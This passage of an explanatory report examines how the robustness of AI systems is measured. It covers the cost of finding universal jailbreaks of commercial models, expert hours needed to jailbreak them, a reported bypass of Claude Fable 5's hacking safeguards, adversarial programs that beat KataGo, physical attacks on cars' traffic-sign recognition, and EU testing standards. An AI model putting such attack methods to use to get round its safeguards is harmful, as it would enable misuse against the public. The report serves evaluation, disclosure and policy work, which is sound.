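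The effect of size is smaller than it looks. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 takes 20 times as much compute to break with the gradient-based attack as the smallest version, but it has 14 times as many parameters, so most of the increase could come from running a larger model. An attacker who pays by the query would care about the price of a query rather than the compute.

The absolute compute figures are also doubtful. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens, so one verdict takes about 32 TFLOPs by the researchers' own formula. That is more than the reported total for several of the attacks, even though the total is meant to include the judge. In any case, this much computation would deter hardly anyone. The gradient-based attack took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes each.

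### The price of a universal jailbreak

In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published a leaderboard that ranks commercial models by the money needed to break them (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers wrote 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They then looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that each work on at least three-quarters of the goals in a domain. A universal jailbreak is much more useful to an attacker than one that gets a single answer, because a harmful project usually involves many questions.

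They built 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced tester built another 500 by hand. Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight goals per domain. If an attack succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new goals, and if it again succeeded on at least half, they ran it on all 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost per random jailbreak |
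|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the lowest average for a single domain is $24, for Grok 4.5 in cyber. The $58 figure is the average cost of an attack that worked in at least one domain. The paper mistakenly describes the $58 attack as one that worked in every domain, but no attack met the standard for Grok 4.5 in biology.

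A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. They assume the attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise tests it on about 100. The expected cost is the price per request, times the average number of requests per candidate, times the number of candidates the attacker has to try. They raise the estimate if the successful attacks are near-copies, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same idea than one of ten different ideas. The resulting estimates, which exclude biology, are $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

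The two measures rank the models in the same order but rank the domains differently. For Grok 4.5, cyber has the lowest average cost of the four domains but the highest cost for the first jailbreak. A developer deciding which safeguard to repair first would therefore put cyber first under one measure and last under the other.

When Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random attacks, they used the 3/n rule to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks are universal. An attacker would then have to try at least 333 attacks on average, which they estimate would cost $14,200 or more. This is a bound on the average cost, so some attackers would spend less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 attacks were universal, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100. The bound is the same for every model and domain where no universal jailbreak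 was found, although their formula uses each model's price per request. It is better read as the limit of what the test could detect than as the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The judge's errors make the 75% standard for a universal jailbreak stricter than it sounds. On 600 replies that people had also labelled, the automated judge missed 23.6% of true successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. At those rates, an attack has to succeed on about 98% of goals to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of successes, an attack that always worked would score only 67% on average. The judge can't have been that inaccurate for every attack, because the expert attacks included ten biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. All four companies' systems also blocked at least 80% of plain biological requests before the model could answer. Biological safeguards therefore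 seem to be stronger, but the missing jailbreaks are weaker evidence of this than a price of over $14,200 suggests.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which they say can work well against the best-defended models. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they exclude the cost of building one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the results "a floor" and says they don't show that a model is safe.

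In the risk formula, a higher price of breaking a model should lower the number of attempts, but nobody has measured by how much. A price of $14,200 might stop a casual attacker but would not stop a government. If an equally capable model can be broken for $58, many of the attackers turned away by a better-defended model will use that one instead. The better defenses then reduce the risk from the developer's own product much more than they reduce the risk to the public.

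### Hours of expert work

Computing costs don't include people's time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has measured how long its specialists take to jailbreak a model. In December 2025, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the institute had found jailbreaks for every leading system it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, and getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. The time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

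At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, 7 hours of work costs $700, more than any of the finite estimates for a first jailbreak of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. For a well-defended model, labour may therefore be a large part of the cost of a jailbreak. But the hours needed depend heavily on the attacker. A specialist who has broken ten similar models will be faster than a newcomer, and a time measured in 2025 is a poor guide to how long an attacker would take with a 2026 model doing the searching. Davies found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break, with scores on capability tests accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

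### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Success rates and costs show how easily a model breaks but don't measure how much a break matters. The US government and Anthropic had a dispute over this in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June: Claude Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted organisations.

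Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

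Anthropic didn't dispute that the bypass worked, but argued that it gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It also said that it had deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and that the bypass had let through only requests of that kind.

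On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, which returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. The company says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". It also reports a letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, cooperate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity.

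Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem seem minor. The company reports that testers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. If so, one narrow finding led to the restrictions, and a low overall attack success rate would not have prevented them.

### Scoring severity

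Software security has had a shared scale for such arguments for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Jailbreaks had none, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools, including other models, can already do.
- Breadth: how many different targets or tasks it works on.
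- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

In the draft Anthropic published after the model's return, the sum of the scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for example if the problem has no quick fix, but may not lower it.

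The axes correspond loosely to the factors in the risk formula. Capability gain and breadth relate to the chance and size of harm, and the other two relate to how many people will try and how often they will succeed. Adding the scores makes sense if each point stands for multiplying the risk by a fixed factor, just as adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers. But a sum can't express a factor of zero. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new adds no risk, however easy it is to find, so the draft has a separate rule that rates any finding with zero capability gain as CJS-0, regardless of the other scores.

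Much of the rating depends on that rule. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe. The same output today would score zero, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding's capability gain would also have been at or near zero, so the scale would probably have put the incident that prompted its creation at the lowest level.

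Measuring the gain from a jailbreak against other tools is reasonable when deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it works less well as a measure of danger to the public. Suppose five companies release models that can be jailbroken to produce the same dangerous tool. Each jailbreak scores zero because an attacker could use any of the other four models, yet the public is worse off than if none of the models could produce it. If every developer points to the other models, none has a reason to fix its own.

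The result also depends on who does the scoring and which findings reach them. The draft leaves room for judgement on every axis, so a developer and a government may score the same finding differently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. Anthropic has opened a programme for reports on Fable 5.

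The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that it covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Such a scale can help a developer and a government agree on which jailbreak is more urgent, but it doesn't give the expected loss, because a level from 0 to 4 doesn't include the number of attacks or the amount of damage.

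## What cannot be measured once a system is in use?

In a test, the testers choose the attacks, keep the system unchanged and see every result. Once the system is in use, attackers choose their own methods, the developer keeps updating it, and many attacks go unnoticed. An accurate test result can therefore be a poor guide to what will happen later.

### Attacks that the tester did not plan for

Every robustness score depends on a list of changes that the attacker may make. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most papers on defences used rules that matched no specific security concern. The usual rules hand the attacker an image and allow only tiny changes to it. Many real attackers can choose their own starting point, and many don't need to hide what they changed. The paper sorts attackers by what they may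 submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can see | Many image benchmarks |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that seems normal to people | Audio that misleads a voice assistant without alarming a listener |
| Anything that still does a required job | A malicious program |
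| Anything at all | A jailbreak |

Jailbreaks of language models came after the paper, but they fit its last category. The boxing match shows how much the usual rules can differ from the real ones. The attacker has to get the stream past a program that looks for copyrighted video, but the viewers want the attacker to succeed and will tolerate obvious changes as long as they can enjoy the match. A detector could withstand every change of up to 8/255 per pixel and still miss most of the streams that people post.

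Better rules would help, but the board game Go shows that even perfect rules aren't enough. A player can only place a stone on a legal point or pass, so testers know exactly what an attacker may do. The best programs also play far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes adversaries, programs trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means without looking ahead to choose its moves. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

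Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a fixed rule that blocked the winning strategy, and trained another adversary. The new adversary found a completely different strategy and won all 1,048 games against the defended KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (a measure of how far KataGo looks ahead), a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The original KataGo lost 72% of games even with 10 million visits. Yet both adversaries play so badly that amateurs can beat them.

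In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With enough search, the final version lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained on, so it would have seemed robust to anyone who tested it only against those. But the ninth adversary, which it had not trained on, won 42% of games even when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits. The researchers also rebuilt KataGo with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, and new adversaries beat that too.

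These results are somewhat encouraging for testers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of one general strategy, so attacks may be less diverse than their number suggests. More search also made the defended program harder to beat. And as Gilmer and colleagues point out, a defender who can wait for the attacker to move first has a large advantage, because they can collect the attacks and train on them. Testers can therefore measure how well a system resists known attacks and how much computation it takes to find another one, but not what share of the effective attacks remains unknown.

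### The model and the system around it

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice a model is part of a larger pipeline. Traffic-sign recognition shows how much the rest of the system can matter. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes what it calls the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Later tests on commercial cars also covered only one car model each.

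In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from leading US brands. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that try to hide a sign from the car, and made one version of each with each of two publicly available machine learning models. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

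| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The attack with the best published score never worked. Only two combinations succeeded, both against the same car's stop sign recognition, and each worked in all three runs. The average of 6.67% therefore does not describe any of the cars, because no attack worked on three of them, while a third of the combinations aimed at the fourth car's stop sign recognition succeeded.

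Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the gap. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it for only one second. They still had it after it had been out of sight for a minute, and cleared it only after driving past its location. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there has to work only once.

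Suppose a car checks for a sign ten times. An attack that hides a real sign in 90% of checks must work every time, so it succeeds against the car with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. An attack that creates a false sign in 10% of checks needs to work only once, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. In a test of the model alone, the first attack would succeed nine times as often as the second, but against the car it succeeds about half as often. These figures assume that the checks are independent. If the checks are so similar that an attack works on either all of them or none, the success rates against the car are also 90% and 10%.

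When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from the published figures of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. Memory can't fully explain the results on real cars, though, because the one car that showed no memory resisted all the attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled had a memory.

Online services also surround their models with other defences. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block bulk attacks, and few events reach the deep learning model in the last layer. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker gets little feedback.

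Account bans can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success, but testing the model cannot show by how much. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. If the service bans an account after five attempts, the chance falls to under 10%. But an attacker with 20 accounts can still make 100 attempts. The ban's effect therefore depends on how hard it is to open new accounts and whether the service can tell that they belong to the same person.

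The model in use can also be less robust than the one that was tested. Developers often shrink a model to run on a phone by storing its numbers less precisely. In their guide for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues warn that the resulting errors can reduce robustness. They also cite work in which a language model seemed harmless at full precision but was harmful after this compression.

Testing the complete system, as Wang and colleagues did with cars, gives a better answer, but only for one configuration at one time. It doesn't show how long that answer stays valid.

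### Updates and shared failures

KataGo's history shows how quickly a result can go out of date. In December 2022, its developer began adding positions based on the known attacks to its training. Later versions defended well against the original adversary. Researchers then trained new adversaries against three of these versions.

| KataGo version | Best-known adversary of the same general type | Win rate | Visits per move |
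|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | Original | 97% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65% | 4,096 |
| May 2024 | Retrained again | 56% | 65,536 |

The rise from 47% to 65% doesn't mean that KataGo became weaker during 2023, because the adversary changed as well. For the same reason, a developer who sees the success rate fall after an update can't tell from that alone how well the update will work once attackers adapt.

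If many organisations run the same model, their failures are correlated, because attackers may be able to reuse one new attack on all of them. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same filter and each has a 1% chance of a break-in each year. The break-ins could have separate causes, or the risk could come from a 1% chance each year that someone finds an attack that works on every copy.

| | Separate causes | One shared attack |
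|---|---|---|
| Average number of break-ins per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year with none | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 in a year | About 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 companies are hit | Practically zero | 1% |

An insurer with enough money to cover 20 break-ins would almost always be safe if the break-ins had separate causes, but a shared attack would bankrupt it.

A clean record is also much weaker evidence when failures have a shared cause. Suppose the 1,000 companies go ten years without a break-in. If break-ins have separate causes, that is 10,000 independent years of experience, and by the 3/n rule the annual risk to each company is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. If they have a shared cause, the attack has had only ten independent chances to appear, and the same record shows only that the annual risk is below 26%.

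Correlated failures also weaken backup systems. Suppose a system uses three models and fails only if an attack fools all of them. If each model is fooled by 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, one attack in a million succeeds. If any attack that fools the first model has a 50% chance of fooling each of the others, 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, of attacks succeed. This is 2,500 times as many, even though each model's own failure rate is the same.

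Systems with different designs may not fail independently. The attack that Wang and colleagues developed against KataGo also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to consistently beat many of these programs with it. Vassilev and colleagues report in the NIST guide that combining several kinds of input, such as images and text, doesn't necessarily protect a model when an attacker alters only one of them.

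Shared software does help defenders, since one update can protect every copy. Testers can also measure how often known attacks transfer between a main system and its backup, which is much better than assuming the two fail independently. But they can't measure this for attacks that nobody has found yet.

### Attacks that nobody counts

Records of real attacks could in principle replace guesses about what attackers do. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the available evidence suggests attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

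The researchers also obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, and experts had to decide on them. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion techniques known for decades.

This sample is badly suited to finding sophisticated attacks, however. It contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it excludes every phishing page that the detector confidently accepted as harmless. An attacker with a good gradient attack would aim for that confident acceptance, as Biggio and colleagues did with malicious PDF files in 2013. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

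Other reviews have similar difficulties. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. A recurring problem is that academics carried out the attack without malice, sometimes against a real product, so it is unclear who else would want to. For systems that detect network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the lack of evidence that any real attacker has used gradients, and notes that outsiders normally can't access them.

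Some successful attacks go undetected, so any count of them is too low, and the number of attempts is seldom public. Suppose a company finds 12 successful attacks in a year. If it detects half of all successes, there were 24, but if it detects 2%, there were 600. If there were between 10,000 and a million attempts, the success rate is between 0.0024% and 6%, a 2,500-fold range. Gray Swan's competitions avoid this problem by recording every attempt, but the participants are volunteers rather than people trying to do harm.

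Whether anyone hears of an attack also depends on who finds it. The bypass behind the dispute over Claude Fable 5 became known because researchers at Amazon found it. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would have had good reason to keep it secret. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. These can reveal attacks that would otherwise stay secret, but the number of reports depends on how much a company pays and how many people are looking, so it doesn't measure how often attacks happen.

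Even the effort behind a single attack is hard to measure. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the team that needed the fewest queries (320) submitted its solution last. The third-place team used 608 queries but submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise, so which attack was cheaper depends on whether queries or working time cost more. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included the cost of people's work.

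Despite these gaps, evidence about real attackers helps decide what to fix first. A company with a limited budget should probably stop the old tricks that people are known to use before it defends against gradient attacks that may never come. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. But attackers' preference for simple methods is less reassuring for language models, where Nasr and colleagues found that skilled people often did better than automated attacks. The phishing data also date from 2022, and attackers can now use a language model for much of the searching.

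### What outsiders can see

Independent testers could check a company's claims, but they usually have only the finished product. Wang and colleagues, for example, borrowed or rented their cars and had no access to the software. They drove at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, and ran each combination only three times because outdoor tests take a lot of effort. Three failed runs are weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If the runs were independent, an attack with a true success rate of 63% would still fail all three times 5% of the time.

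Drivers can learn little even from the successful tests, because the researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars. They named five models and tested four of them, but did not reveal which one the attacks had fooled. More broadly, Apruzzese and colleagues report that it is hard to find a real machine learning system that researchers may openly test, and that only half of the papers they reviewed had publicly available code.

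Regulators can demand more than an outside researcher can. The EU AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, which include some products' safety components and systems for certain sensitive uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including adversarial examples.

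None of these duties applies yet. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

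### The missing standards

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. If a provider follows an official harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the cybersecurity standard as still in development.

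A draft of that standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), appeared in May. The public consultation ran until 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a listing by the German standards body DIN. The draft has sections on adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, events that require a new test, and criteria for passing. Its introduction states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the document does not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

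The draft's definition of adversarial examples is narrower than the Act's and could bring back the problem that Gilmer and colleagues described. The Act defines them as inputs designed to make a model err, while the draft defines them as inputs with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input". A provider could satisfy the draft's definition by testing only tiny changes and ignoring the larger ones that attackers prefer. The draft has a separate section on generative models and covers prompt injection, so the narrower definition matters most for systems such as image classifiers and malware detectors.

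Correcting such details may take time. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let AI standards skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. Comments on standards that skip the vote will be dealt with only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced a request for more openness in the process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

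### Which demands can anyone check today?

A provider or an inspector could already check some of what Article 15 requires.

| Requirement | Can anyone check it today? |
|---|---|
| The instructions state the system's accuracy and the measure used | Yes. Checking that the figure is correct also requires suitable test data |
| The provider has measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate | An inspector can confirm that they exist, but only partly whether they work |
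| The system is "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults | Partly. Testers can estimate failure rates for stated faults, but not the best rate that anyone could achieve |
| The system resists outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses | Only for the attacks tried, or within the limits of a certificate |
| Robustness is "appropriate" and consistent throughout the system's life | No. There is no agreed threshold, and later versions and attacks don't exist yet |

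Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement, which would help supply the missing threshold. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with researchers' terms. This is difficult partly because, as Vassilev and colleagues write in the NIST guide, papers on defences use such different assumptions and methods that their results routinely cannot be compared.

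Better benchmarks wouldn't remove the theoretical limits that the NIST guide describes. The guide cites a proof by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them correctly, so the legal duty to detect attacks is no easier to meet in full than the duty to resist them. The guide also cites a result implying that if a language model has any chance of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it would therefore leave the model open to attack.

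They still see a use for testing, which can close off many routes and make an attack too difficult for most people who might try it. But for high-stakes systems, they suggest that organisations may need measures beyond testing. For prompt injection, designers can assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage, for example by giving separate models different permissions or by letting a model handle untrusted material only through a narrow interface. An inspector can check those permissions directly. If a model that reads incoming email can't send any, an attacker who takes control of it can't make it forward the user's messages, however often the attack succeeds.
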